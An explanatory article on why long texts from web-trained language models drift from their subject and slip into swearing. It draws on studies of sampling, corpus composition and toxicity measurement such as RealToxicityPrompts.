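# Topic drift and coarse language in long text from web-trained language models

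## How a language model writes a long text

Language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, and people use them to write stories, reports and essays that run to thousands of words. Text of that length can wander off its subject, which researchers call topic drift. It can also slip into swearing and crude wording that nobody asked for. Both problems arise partly because the models learn from web text and partly because they write one small unit at a time.

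### Tokens and sampling

A language model writes in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Given some text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a vocabulary of only four words. After "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

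These probabilities come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers run the model over a web corpus, a large collection of text from web pages, and at every position the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. In the example, the penalty is 0.82 if the next word is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that". The program then adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to reduce the penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is polite or stays on topic, so a token from a forum quarrel counts as much as one from an encyclopedia, and the model learns to continue both kinds of text.

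A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a decoding rule then picks one. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token. Its output is generic and often repeats itself, so Jurafsky and Martin give random sampling as the usual method, in which each token's chance of being picked equals its probability. Plain sampling sometimes picks a token that makes little sense. There are tens of thousands of such tokens at any given point, and although each is very improbable, their combined probability is noticeable. If it is 1% at each step, a text of 300 tokens has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them.

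Temperature is one control on the lottery. Before the model's raw scores $u_i$ become probabilities, the program divides each of them by a number τ:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At 10, the four words are almost equally likely, with probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27. But as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, no temperature setting brings a token's probability to exactly zero, so the model can still pick nonsensical tokens from the tail.

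Top-p sampling cuts off the tail of unlikely tokens by keeping only the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescaling those probabilities to sum to one. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. With p at 0.9 in the example, "all", "the" and "your" are kept because their probabilities add up to 0.92, "that" is dropped, and the probability of "all" rises to 0.48. The set may hold hundreds of tokens where almost any noun would fit, and perhaps only one in the middle of a fixed phrase. Typical values of p are between 0.9 and 0.95.

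Holtzman and colleagues tested these rules on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. One prompt was a mock news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. A search for the most probable continuation repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. With unrestricted sampling, the text described the unicorns as Bolivian cattle and then drifted to television reporters. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and a newer model would not fail this badly on a single paragraph, but choosing a temperature still involves a trade-off between dull and erratic text.

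### From one sentence to the next

This example uses invented probabilities to show how repeated draws build a text. Suppose a story so far reads "Marta rowed out to the lighthouse at dusk. The lamp was". The model gives "dark" a probability of 0.5, "out" 0.2 and "lit" 0.1, and divides the rest among many other words. The program draws "dark", adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the whole text. This time the model gives a full stop 0.6 and "and" 0.2, and the program draws the full stop. On the third run, the model gives "She" 0.4 and "The" 0.15, and the program draws "She". After a few more draws, the new sentence reads "She swore and radioed her brother."

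The opening did not mention a brother, so a sentence about him was very unlikely until the model wrote one. Now the most likely continuations are about whether he answers. The swearing also makes further swearing more likely, since a heroine who swears on page one of a book tends to swear again on page two. If the model had drawn "lit" after "She", the story might have stayed with the lamp. Jurafsky and Martin describe the general rule that the model conditions on both the opening and its own later output. This is called self-conditioning, and it is one suspected cause of topic drift in long texts.

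The loop ends when the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. One such limit is the context window, the most text a model can take into account at once. Barolo gives the context window of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 400,000 tokens, of which up to 128,000 can be output. That is about a full-length novel, so the first sentence of an ordinary short story stays within the window, though its influence may still weaken. Barolo notes that models give less attention to the middle of a long input than to its beginning and end, and that they perform worse when the window is completely full.

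### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues text, and it continues a request like any other text. Jurafsky and Martin reprint two failures from early work with GPT, both of which are reasonable continuations of web text. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. When told to translate "The small dog" into French, it wrote that the small dog crossed the road.

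Developers correct this by fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, preferences or rewards. They first train the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses. Then they usually have people or other models compare pairs of answers, and train the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. This second step matters for swearing because it supplies examples of what *not* to write. The resulting instruction-tuned model still predicts and samples tokens, but with different probabilities.

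Many recent models go through a further stage of training that rewards correct answers to problems in mathematics and other fields where a program can check the result. These models write reasoning text, which users usually do not see, before or between their answers. Agents, which carry out tasks by calling other programs, can write a great deal of it. The language in this text may differ from the language in the answers. *Sweary AI* (Wilton, November 2026) describes tests in which the evaluation firm Vals AI found swearing in the reasoning text of 14 of 102 models, but not in the output that reached users. So a result from a base model is weak evidence about a chat assistant's answers, and clean answers from an assistant are weak evidence about its reasoning text.

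### Topic drift

In topic drift, a text moves away from the subject it was given or began with, although the task did not call for it. In *Idea-Gated Transformers* (2025), a baseline model continued the opening "The bat flew out of the cave and hit the" with "ground" and went straight on to Batman and his creators. The researchers chose ambiguous openings to provoke drift, so the example doesn't show how common it is. Judging drift requires first deciding what the subject is, and an ambiguous opening makes that difficult. For another opening, "The bank collapsed because the current flow was", the researchers count a continuation about deposits as on topic, although "current flow" suggests a river at least as strongly.

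Fiction makes that harder. Holtzman and colleagues separate directed tasks such as translation, where the input fixes most of the output, from open-ended ones such as storytelling, where many continuations are acceptable. Suppose Marta's story moves to a courtroom because her brother is on trial for putting out the lamp. This is plot, because the new scene follows from the old one. If the courtroom is hearing a stranger's divorce and the lighthouse never comes back, the story has probably drifted, though the user might have asked for a rambling narrator or might be happy with two plots that meet in the last chapter.

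Some researchers use "drift" for a decline in accuracy. In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) define semantic drift broadly, as a departure from the prompt's subject that brings a growing loss of relevance, coherence or truthfulness, but they measure factual accuracy. They had models write short biographies and scored how cleanly each one split into correct facts followed by wrong ones. A score of 1 means a perfect split, and a thorough mixture would score about 0.5. Meta's LLaMa2-70B averaged 0.78. One of its biographies, of the actor Matthew Perry, stayed on topic throughout but ended by giving him a university education and fraternity membership he never had.

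A text stuck in a loop drifts very little, so a low drift score can be a sign of repetition rather than good writing. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) measures drift as the change in content between the start and end of a passage. Greedy decoding scored 0.454, while every other method scored above 0.88. The paper attributes the low score to greedy text repeating the same words throughout.

Repetition and topic drift also appear as separate faults in *RangeSWA* (2026), a study of diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in stages instead of writing from left to right. In its sample texts, a model whose tokens could draw on the entire passage repeated itself, while one whose tokens could draw only on nearby text strayed from the subject. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) also lists topic drift, repetitive phrasing and internal contradiction as separate problems of models that write more than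 10,000 words.

### Coarse language

Coarse language is swearing, obscenity and crude sexual wording, whether or not it has a target. If Marta, alone in her boat, says "Shit, the lamp's out," her language is coarse but insults nobody. *Challenges in Discriminating Profanity from Hate Speech* (2018) notes that people often swear in everyday conversation for emphasis, without hostility. It adds that classifiers trained to detect bullying or hate speech often rely on profanity as a clue, which leads them to confuse it with abuse.

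Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably make someone leave a discussion. Perspective is Google's comment-scoring service, for years the standard tool in this research, and it closes at the end of 2026. Most people would consider "Even your mother is tired of you" toxic, though it contains no swear word. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) explains why such sentences are hard for software to detect. A plain word list finds offensive wording quite well, but abuse depends on intention, and an abusive writer can avoid every word on the list.

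Hate speech is narrower because it attacks people for belonging to a group. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) notes that a personal attack, by contrast, need not involve the victim's identity. A courteous essay arguing that some ethnic group should lose the vote is hate speech, even if it contains no coarse words. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) treats hate speech as one form of toxic language and distinguishes both from swearing alone.

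Finally, sexual content is a subject, and a writer can handle it in any register. It is usually coarse in a dirty joke but not in a leaflet on contraception. The documentation of the *perspective package*, software built around Google's service, lists separate scores for profanity and sexually explicit text. Its profanity label, which covers swear words, curses and other obscene language, comes closest to coarse language as defined here.

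Topic drift is always a fault, because its definition excludes any change the task called for. Coarse language is a fault only when it breaks the standard set by the request, the genre or the expected readers. Dockers in a crime novel may swear on every page, and milder language would make the book worse, but a single "shit" is too many in a bedtime story for five-year-olds. Readers also disagree about what is offensive. GeekWire, a technology news site, observed in an article on toxic output that language offensive to one group may be innocuous to another. The difficult cases are requests for just "a short story", where the standard in effect comes from the model's training.

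IBM's question-answering system Watson is an early and rather mild case of data shaping a machine's language. After Watson beat two *Jeopardy!* champions in 2011, the IBM researcher Eric Brown tried to teach it informal English from the Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang. The *Fortune* article *Teaching IBM's Watson the meaning of 'OMG'* (Lev-Ram, 2013) reports that Watson could not tell polite language from profanity, and in tests it used the word "bullshit" in an answer to a researcher. Brown's team of 35 built a filter against swearing and removed the dictionary from Watson's memory.

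Later accounts describe more swearing. GeekWire says Watson was "swearing up a storm" and Wilton says it peppered its answers with the word, while Lev-Ram reports one instance and partly blames Wikipedia. Watson also worked differently from today's language models. Its makers could remove the offending source, but a pretrained model has no separate dictionary to remove, because training has blended the whole corpus into its weights.

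## What web text contains and how training passes it on

Much of the text used to train today's language models comes from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages with a new release every month. The release for November and December 2020 held 2.6 billion pages. Developers rarely train on all of it. They keep the languages they want, drop duplicates and broken pages, and often filter for quality, so two corpora drawn from Common Crawl can differ considerably.

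C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is an early example. Its makers removed pages that came from sites on a blocklist or contained words from a list of offensive terms. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), the English version leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news. However, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) found in *What's In My Big Data?* that even its most common source of pages, the *New York Times*, supplies less than 0.05% of them.

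OpenAI built a corpus called WebText for GPT-2 from about eight million pages that Reddit users had linked to. Other researchers used much the same method to build OpenWebText, an open imitation of it. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) puts the overlap between the two at only about 29%.

Newer corpora such as the Pile and RedPajama add books, academic papers and computer code to the web pages. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens. A random sample of 8,358 of its documents contains 4,545 Reddit submissions, 1,708 entries from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, 1,642 other web pages, 450 scientific articles and 13 books. These are counts of documents, and one book can hold as many tokens as hundreds of Reddit posts.

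### What the pages are about

Makers of large web corpora seldom say what subjects the corpora cover. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned, 200-billion-token portion of Common Crawl into 24 topics and, separately, into 24 formats. Labelling every page with a large model would have been too expensive, so they had Meta's Llama-3.1-405B label a sample, trained two small classifiers to imitate it, and ran those over the whole corpus. On pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the classifiers matched its topic label 93.5% of the time and its format label 91.8% of the time. Those were the easier pages, so the overall error is probably somewhat larger.

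No topic reaches a tenth of the corpus. Entertainment is the largest at 8.1%, followed by politics at 7.9%, finance and business at 7.5%, and sports and fitness at 7.3%. Adult content accounts for 1.1%. The formats are less evenly distributed. Personal blogs make up 22.9%, product pages 11.5%, news articles 9.0%, and comment sections (including discussion forums) 8.3%, while creative writing is only 1.9%. A model trained on this corpus alone would see about twelve times as much blogging as creative writing, and over four times as much online commenting, so it would learn rather little about storytelling unless developers added books.

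Wettig and colleagues also found that a web page's topic and format are nearly independent. Political text appears in newspapers, on blogs and in comments under videos, so a page's topic is a poor guide to its format. A model can therefore stay on the subject it was given and still drift from the style of a newspaper to that of a comment section.

The mix changes again when developers keep only the pages that score highest on a quality filter. Wettig and colleagues applied two popular filters, keeping roughly the top 15% of tokens with each. FineWeb-Edu, which rates educational value, cut entertainment from 8.1% to 1.6% and comment sections from 8.3% to 4.4%, removed almost all adult content, and raised science and technology from 4.1% to 15.8%. DCLM-fasttext, which favors text that resembles a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, raised comment sections to 12.4% and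 creative writing to 5.4%, and slightly raised the share of adult content. Two models trained on "filtered Common Crawl" may therefore have learned from quite different text.

### How much of it is sexual or toxic

How much sexual content and hate speech a study finds in web text depends heavily on the detector. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) took a random 1% of the files in the late-2020 Common Crawl and filtered them by language, which left 5.8 million pages. They searched these for sexual content with a list of terms drawn from adult websites, and for hate speech with a second word list and two classifiers, one of them a neural network trained on social media posts.

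Gehman and colleagues ran WebText and OpenWebText through Perspective and counted a document as toxic if its toxicity score, an estimated probability, was at least 0.5. They applied the same threshold to Perspective's scores for profanity and sexual content. Elazar and colleagues compared ten corpora using a different classifier and a word list.

| Corpus | What the researchers counted | Share of documents |
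|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, late 2020 | At least 1, 3 or 10 listed sexual terms (Luccioni and Viviano) | 2.36%, 1.36%, 0.73% |
| Common Crawl, late 2020 | Hate speech, by three detectors (Luccioni and Viviano) | 4.02% to 6.38% |
| WebText | Toxicity, profanity, sexual content (Gehman and colleagues) | 4.3%, 4.1%, 4.4% |
| OpenWebText | Toxicity, profanity, sexual content (Gehman and colleagues) | 2.1%, 2.5%, 3.1% |
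| OpenWebText | Toxic language, by classifier and by word list (Elazar and colleagues) | 16.47%, 13.8% |
| C4 | Toxic language, by classifier and by word list (Elazar and colleagues) | 5.75%, 0.01% |

OpenWebText's toxic share is 2.1% by one method and 16.47% by another, so comparing corpora makes sense only when the detector is the same. A word list finds almost nothing in C4, most likely because its makers had already used a word list to clean it, yet a classifier still flags more than 5% of its documents. Word lists also produce many false alarms. Requiring only one match from the hate-speech list flagged 17.78% of Common Crawl pages, so Luccioni and Viviano required three.

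WebText scores worse than OpenWebText on both toxicity and profanity, which is odd because OpenAI blocked links from sexually explicit and offensive Reddit communities when it built WebText.

### Where the swearing is

Although the average is a few percent, this material is spread unevenly across the web. Of the pages with at least one sexual term, 31% have ten or more, which would be very unlikely if the terms were scattered at random.

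Luccioni and Viviano also divided their pages into three equal groups by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, using a model trained on high-quality, Wikipedia-like text. Ten or more sexual terms appeared on 1.98% of pages in the worst-predicted group, about 25 times the 0.08% in the best-predicted group. Hate speech followed this pattern only weakly. By the three-match rule, it appeared on 8.26% of the worst-predicted pages and 6.19% of the best-predicted ones. Racist argument can be grammatical and quite well written, which makes it more like encyclopedia text than the text of pornographic sites tends to be.

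Gehman and colleagues used Reddit links to trace documents to the communities that had shared them. At least 3% of OpenWebText, or 212,000 documents, had appeared in communities that Reddit later banned or restricted. These documents scored higher than the rest on toxicity and every other Perspective label, including profanity. News sites with a poor record for accuracy also had a larger share of toxic documents, though the correlation between accuracy and toxic share was moderate (−0.35).

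Toxic language is also concentrated in fiction. GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, learned from about 7,000 books, and a sample of 100,000 sentences from that collection contained high levels of toxicity as measured by Perspective. Characters in novels insult each other, and Perspective scores the words regardless of who says them. The anonymous forum 4chan is an extreme case. *Dolma* lists posts from 4chan's politics board among the texts for testing models and describes them as having high rates of toxic content.

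### Why training reproduces the proportions

The cross-entropy loss is the average of the pretraining penalty over a corpus of N tokens:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log q_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, $x_t$ for the token at position t, $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before it, and $q_\theta$ for the probability the model assigns.

Now collect all positions in the corpus where the preceding text is the same, and call that text c. Suppose token x comes next in a share p(x|c) of these cases. The average penalty there splits into two parts:

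$$-\sum_x p(x|c)\log q(x|c) = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x|c)\log p(x|c)}_{\text{entropy of the data}} + \underbrace{\sum_x p(x|c)\log\frac{p(x|c)}{q(x|c)}}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

The entropy measures how spread out the possible next tokens are in the corpus. It is fixed, so training can lower the loss only by reducing the mismatch.

The mismatch is never negative. For any positive number z, log z is at most z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. Putting q/p in place of z gives

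$$\sum_x p\log\frac{q}{p} \;\le\; \sum_x p\left(\frac{q}{p}-1\right) = \sum_x q - \sum_x p \;\le\; 0$$

where the sums run over the tokens that do occur after c. The left-hand side is the mismatch with its sign reversed, so the mismatch is at least zero, and it equals zero only when q matches p for every token. The loss therefore reaches its minimum when the model's conditional probabilities equal those of the data.

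In practice, almost any passage longer than a sentence or two occurs only once in a corpus, so there is no meaningful share p to match, and the model has to generalise from similar passages. It can learn the typical features of each kind of text well, and it learns them in proportion to how often they are repeated, because every copy of a page adds to the loss. Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents in RedPajama are duplicates, and that one notice that visitors must register before logging in occurs 1.8 million times in OSCAR, another web corpus.

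An example with invented numbers shows what this means for swearing. Suppose a corpus consists of articles and forum comments, all equally long, with nine articles for every comment. In the articles one word in 10,000 is a swear word, and in the comments one in 100. The rate for the whole corpus is

$$0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.00109$$

or about one word in 900. The comments are a tenth of the text and supply 92% of the swearing.

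About 1% of the words in comments are swear words. If a model predicts whether the next word in a comment is a swear word using that 1% rate, its average penalty is 0.056. The penalty rises to 0.070 if the model uses 0.1%, roughly the rate for the whole corpus, and to 0.081 if it uses 5%. Training therefore corrects a model that predicts too few swear words in comments as well as one that predicts too many. It also encourages the model to distinguish between genres, because using the overall rate everywhere increases the penalty in both comments and other text.

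The opening of a text can therefore greatly raise the expected rate of swearing, even when the opening itself is harmless. Suppose one comment in 50 begins with "Actually," but only one article in 1,000 does. The odds that a text with this opening is a comment rather than an article are 0.1 × 0.02 to 0.9 × 0.001, which gives about a 69% chance that it is a comment. The expected rate of swearing rises to 0.69%, more than six times the corpus average.

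Sampling settings can weaken the effect. With a top-p threshold of 90%, a swear word with a probability of 1% may be excluded because more likely words already add up to 90%. Even a model that matched its corpus perfectly would then produce swear words less often than they appear in the corpus.

### What base models write

Gehman and colleagues tested this with GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and CTRL, base models released between 2018 and 2020. CTRL was trained on documents labeled by source, and users can put one of these labels before a prompt. The researchers ran CTRL once with the label for web links and once with the label for Wikipedia. They generated samples of at most 20 tokens from each model, with a temperature of 1 and top-p of 0.9.

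RealToxicityPrompts first gave each model only the marker for the start of a document and collected 10,000 samples from each. Its main measure was expected maximum toxicity, the average of the highest score found among a fixed number of samples. For GPT-2 it was 0.65 in 100 samples. All the models passed 0.5 within 100 samples, and most passed 0.9 within 1,000. GPT-1, which was trained on novels, reached high scores in fewer samples than the others, and CTRL with the Wikipedia label scored clearly lower.

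The figure of 0.65 describes the worst sample in 100, so it can't be compared directly with the 4.3% of documents in the corpus that are toxic. In sets of 25 samples, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic text 33% of the time. If the samples are independent, about 1.6% of individual samples are toxic. That rate is lower than that of the training documents but of the same order, and a 20-token fragment and a whole web page are too different for a closer comparison.

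The researchers then took 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, cut each in half, and had every model continue the first half 25 times. The chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic ranged across models from 82% to 90% after a toxic opening, and from 44% to 60% after a non-toxic one. Openings with more profanity also led to more profanity in GPT-2's continuations, though the correlation was weak (0.17).

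The way the prompts were chosen explains part of the result for non-toxic openings, which is often quoted as a sign that innocent text leads models to produce toxic language. Half of the original sentences were toxic as a whole, but only about 22,000 of the openings were, so more than a third of the "non-toxic" openings must come from sentences that turned toxic in their second half. Some of them end in the middle of a stock phrase, such as "full of", and a model that has learned web text well ought to complete many of those rudely. GPT-2 would probably have produced less toxicity in response to ordinary requests than it did with this deliberately difficult set of openings.

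When given an opening to continue, CTRL's Wikipedia setting came out almost level with the other models. Its figures were 44% after non-toxic text and 82% after toxic text, against 50% and 85% for CTRL's web setting. Gehman and colleagues call this surprising for a model "trained on just Wikipedia", but they also describe CTRL as one model with one set of weights, whose training included web text and books. The Wikipedia label only makes Wikipedia-like text more likely. Half a sentence from an angry web page is evidence for a different genre, and it seems to have outweighed the label.

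Comparisons between different models leave room for doubt because the models differ in more than their data. A further experiment came closer to isolating the effect of the data by keeping the model and training method the same and changing only the text. The researchers continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 of the most toxic documents in OpenWebText, and separately on a similar number of the least toxic. The chance of at least one toxic text in 25 unprompted samples rose from 33% to 93% after training on the most toxic documents and fell to 9% after training on the least toxic.

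### What fine-tuned models write when nobody sets a subject

Subjects are harder to trace to training text than swearing is. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) used sixteen recent models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek families. They wrote 36 openings that named no subject, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down.", including some that were only punctuation. Each model produced 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. GPT-OSS-120B then labelled the subject of each text.

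All sixteen models had been fine-tuned, but the researchers left out the chat template, the fixed markers that normally show where a user's message begins and ends. The models were therefore continuing plain text, much as a base model does, but with fine-tuned weights. Their results belong somewhere between those for base models and those for chat assistants.

The model families differed sharply in subject matter. GPT-OSS wrote about programming in 27.1% of its texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Together, the two subjects made up 22.7% of Qwen's texts and 19.9% of DeepSeek's. Llama's most frequent subject was literature, at 9.1%, followed by psychology and philosophy. Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions. The labels are somewhat rough, since GPT-OSS-120B and Claude-4.5-Opus gave the same label to only 75% of a subset of about 33,000 texts. However, all three labelling models tried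 labelled more than half of GPT-OSS's output as mathematics or programming.

These figures may reflect each family's training data. Kwon and Zou suggest this for Qwen's exam questions, but only as a hypothesis they could not check, because the developers do not disclose the exact training mixes. Some output does look like raw web text. One Llama sample got stuck repeating invitations to follow somebody on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram.

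In the web corpus that Wettig and colleagues labelled, software development makes up just over 2%, and science and technology, which includes mathematics, makes up 4.1%. GPT-OSS's shares of both are far higher. Religion makes up 4.8% of the corpus, compared with 4.6% of DeepSeek's texts, 2.6% of Qwen's, 1.9% of Llama's, and less than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's. The comparison is rough because the categories don't line up exactly, and the corpus figures count tokens while the model figures count texts. But GPT-OSS differs from the corpus by a factor of ten or more in programming and nearly a hundred in religion. Differences in labelling can't explain gaps that large, so GPT-OSS's output doesn't reflect the open web's natural mix of topics.

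That leaves at least two explanations, which the experiment can't distinguish. OpenAI may have pretrained GPT-OSS on a great deal of code and mathematics, or later training that rewards correct answers in those subjects may have shifted what the model writes by default. Models in the same family mostly wrote about similar subjects whatever their size, which fits both explanations because they tend to share a corpus and a fine-tuning method.

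The form of the request also affects the output. Article-style openings such as "This article presents," led to more medicine and biology, while conversational ones led to more mathematics and programming. When the chat template was restored and "Let's think step by step." was given as a user's message, the output was often just a question about what the user would like to think about. In a smaller test, Kwon and Zou prompted fourteen models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time. With the template, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, the answers also included mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows. The weights were the same in both cases, so the corpus can't account for the difference.

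In normal use, assistants can choose subjects very different from those of most web text. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) asked twenty models to write about anything they wanted, in any format and style. Each model wrote 20 essays at a temperature of 1.0. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative". The most common themes were memory (38 essays) and attention (28), and others included silence, stillness and imperfection. Few essays were informational, and hardly any seem to have covered entertainment, sport or shopping, which are common on the web. Three of the models, including GPT-OSS-120B, were also used in the experiment with bare openings.

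Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, propose a two-step explanation. Next-token training makes frequent topics and broad, familiar emotions likely, and training on human preferences then favours whatever pleases the most readers. The first step follows from the loss function. The second is plausible and would help explain why models from ten companies wrote such similar essays. But the paper doesn't measure any training data, and in its experiment GPT-4o wrote stories from given premises, so it doesn't test how models choose a subject. Wang and colleagues had no base models to compare with either. A fair test would give the same openings to the base and fine-tuned versions of a model whose training corpus is public.

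Fine-tuned models also differ from the web in how they handle obscenity. When Wang and colleagues had models choose which of two questions to answer, the models avoided obscenity more than any other feature. The researchers estimated that a model would pick an obscene question over an otherwise similar clean one only about one time in fifteen. The experiment didn't measure how often models swear in their own writing.

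## Why a long text leaves its subject

A current model can write a sound paragraph on almost any subject, but in a long text each paragraph builds on the ones before it. In a 5,000-word story of about fifty paragraphs, a mistake in the tenth can affect the next forty. Topic drift has four likely causes: the model builds on an off-topic sentence, the opening falls outside the context window, the model makes little use of distant text that is still inside the window, and small prediction errors add up. Experiments rarely separate these causes completely, and most measure something other than a change of subject.

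### Building on an off-topic sentence

In Marta's story, one chance mention of a brother made him the likely subject of the next sentence. If the next few draws are about his old job selling fishing permits, the most recent text is then mostly about permits. Pretraining doesn't make a return to the lamp especially likely, because once the text of a web page turns to fishing permits, it usually stays on that subject.

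The clearest test of this self-conditioning uses arithmetic. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

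The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, so length was not the only problem. Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100 when every earlier answer was right, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models continue a pattern of errors for the same reason they can learn from examples in a prompt. They also found self-conditioning in agents, on tests that included online shopping.

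Qwen3 models that wrote reasoning text before each answer did not show the effect, even when the whole history was wrong. Removing earlier turns from the context helped models without reasoning text, but a story is hard to continue without its earlier paragraphs. The experiment doesn't show whether reasoning text protects against an off-topic sentence as well as it does against a wrong total.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, come closer to testing a change of subject. They gave a base model and its instruction-tuned version open requests such as "Think of a food" and sampled 50 answers to each. The instruction-tuned version settled on the same topic far more often. They then made answers begin with a topic they had chosen, such as "Haggis is". Over roughly the next 300 tokens, the instruction-tuned model was less certain of each next token than when the request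 had been about haggis, while the base model was more certain. A base model may continue from whatever beginning it is given, whereas a fine-tuned one is still influenced by the topic it would have chosen. But haggis is a good answer to the request, so the experiment tests a change of planned answer more than a departure from the subject.

Some evidence from conversations suggests that models have difficulty getting back on course. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* cites a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues, which found that models do not recover after they go wrong in a conversation.

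### Losing the opening

If the context window held just the latest 500 tokens, the lighthouse could influence page ten of Marta's story only if every page in between had mentioned it. Each page would take its subject from the page before and could change it.

*RangeSWA* contains an example of this from a small diffusion model, with each token's attention restricted to the nearest 252 tokens and the first four of the text. One sample of 1,375 words opened with someone pleased at the progress of some players and ended with institutions, secrecy and shipments from Norway, which the paper sums up as "Sports to central banking". This is a single sample, and the comparison is complicated because the restriction also gave more weight to the control tokens that guide the diffusion process. In texts of about 8,000 tokens, a window of 1,280 tokens still gave a perplexity of 162. Correcting the influence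 of the control tokens reduced it to 24 without restoring any distant text, so losing the opening was only part of the problem.

Today's assistants have context windows much longer than a short story, so this cause probably matters most for long-running agents and for software that discards old text to save money.

The opening can also lose influence while it is still inside the window. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, measured this for an LSTM, a type of model that was common before today's transformers. They compared the model's uncertainty about the next word $W_t$ when it has only the last τ words with its uncertainty when it has all the earlier text:

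$$I_\tau = H(W_t \mid \text{last } \tau \text{ words}) - H(W_t \mid \text{all earlier words})$$

H is the entropy, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The difference $I_\tau$ is the uncertainty that the more distant text removes. The researchers could calculate only an upper limit for it, which was 0.62 nats for text more than five words back, 0.42 for more than ten and 0.21 for more than thirty. The model's total uncertainty was about 4 nats.

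A low figure isn't necessarily a fault. After "She tied the boat to the", the recent words largely determine the next one, and even a perfect model would gain little from using the first page. The opening matters most at a few points, such as the start of a new paragraph. However, the pretraining penalty is an average over all tokens, so poor predictions at those few points raise it only slightly.

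Newer models use distant text far better than an LSTM did, as the near-perfect results at turn 100 show. They can still lose track of one thing while doing everything else well. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models keep a written count, adding one at each step. Blocks of extra text in the context damaged the count far more than they damaged the rest of the work at each step. A story about a lighthouse may likewise stop mentioning the lighthouse while its sentences stay good.

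### An invented example with two states

A simple calculation shows how a small risk in each paragraph can become a large one over a whole text. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that a text is always either on its subject or off it. If one paragraph is on the subject, the next one is too with a probability of 0.98. If a paragraph is off the subject, the next one returns to it with a probability of 0.01. Let $p_t$ be the chance that the text is on its subject after t further paragraphs. Then

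$$p_{t+1} = 0.98\,p_t + 0.01\,(1-p_t) = 0.01 + 0.97\,p_t$$

A text that starts on its subject has $p_0 = 1$, and the solution is

$$p_t = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,(0.97)^t$$

| Paragraphs after the opening | Chance of being on the subject |
|---|---|
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 70% |
| 50 | 48% |
| 100 | 37% |

After 50 paragraphs, 36.4% of texts have never left the subject, and another 11.5% have left it and come back.

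The chance that a text is on its subject levels off at one third. With each paragraph, 2% of the texts on their subject leave it and 1% of those off it return, so departures and returns balance when twice as many texts are off their subject as on it. On average, a text stays on its subject for 50 paragraphs at a time and off it for 100. The long-run level does not depend on how the text began.

Raising the probability of returning to the subject from 0.01 to 0.10 would raise the long-run share of text on the subject to 83%, even if the probability of leaving stayed the same. Halving the probability of leaving instead would raise that share only to 50%. A model that often leaves its subject can still produce a fairly good long text if something keeps bringing it back, which is one purpose of an outline.

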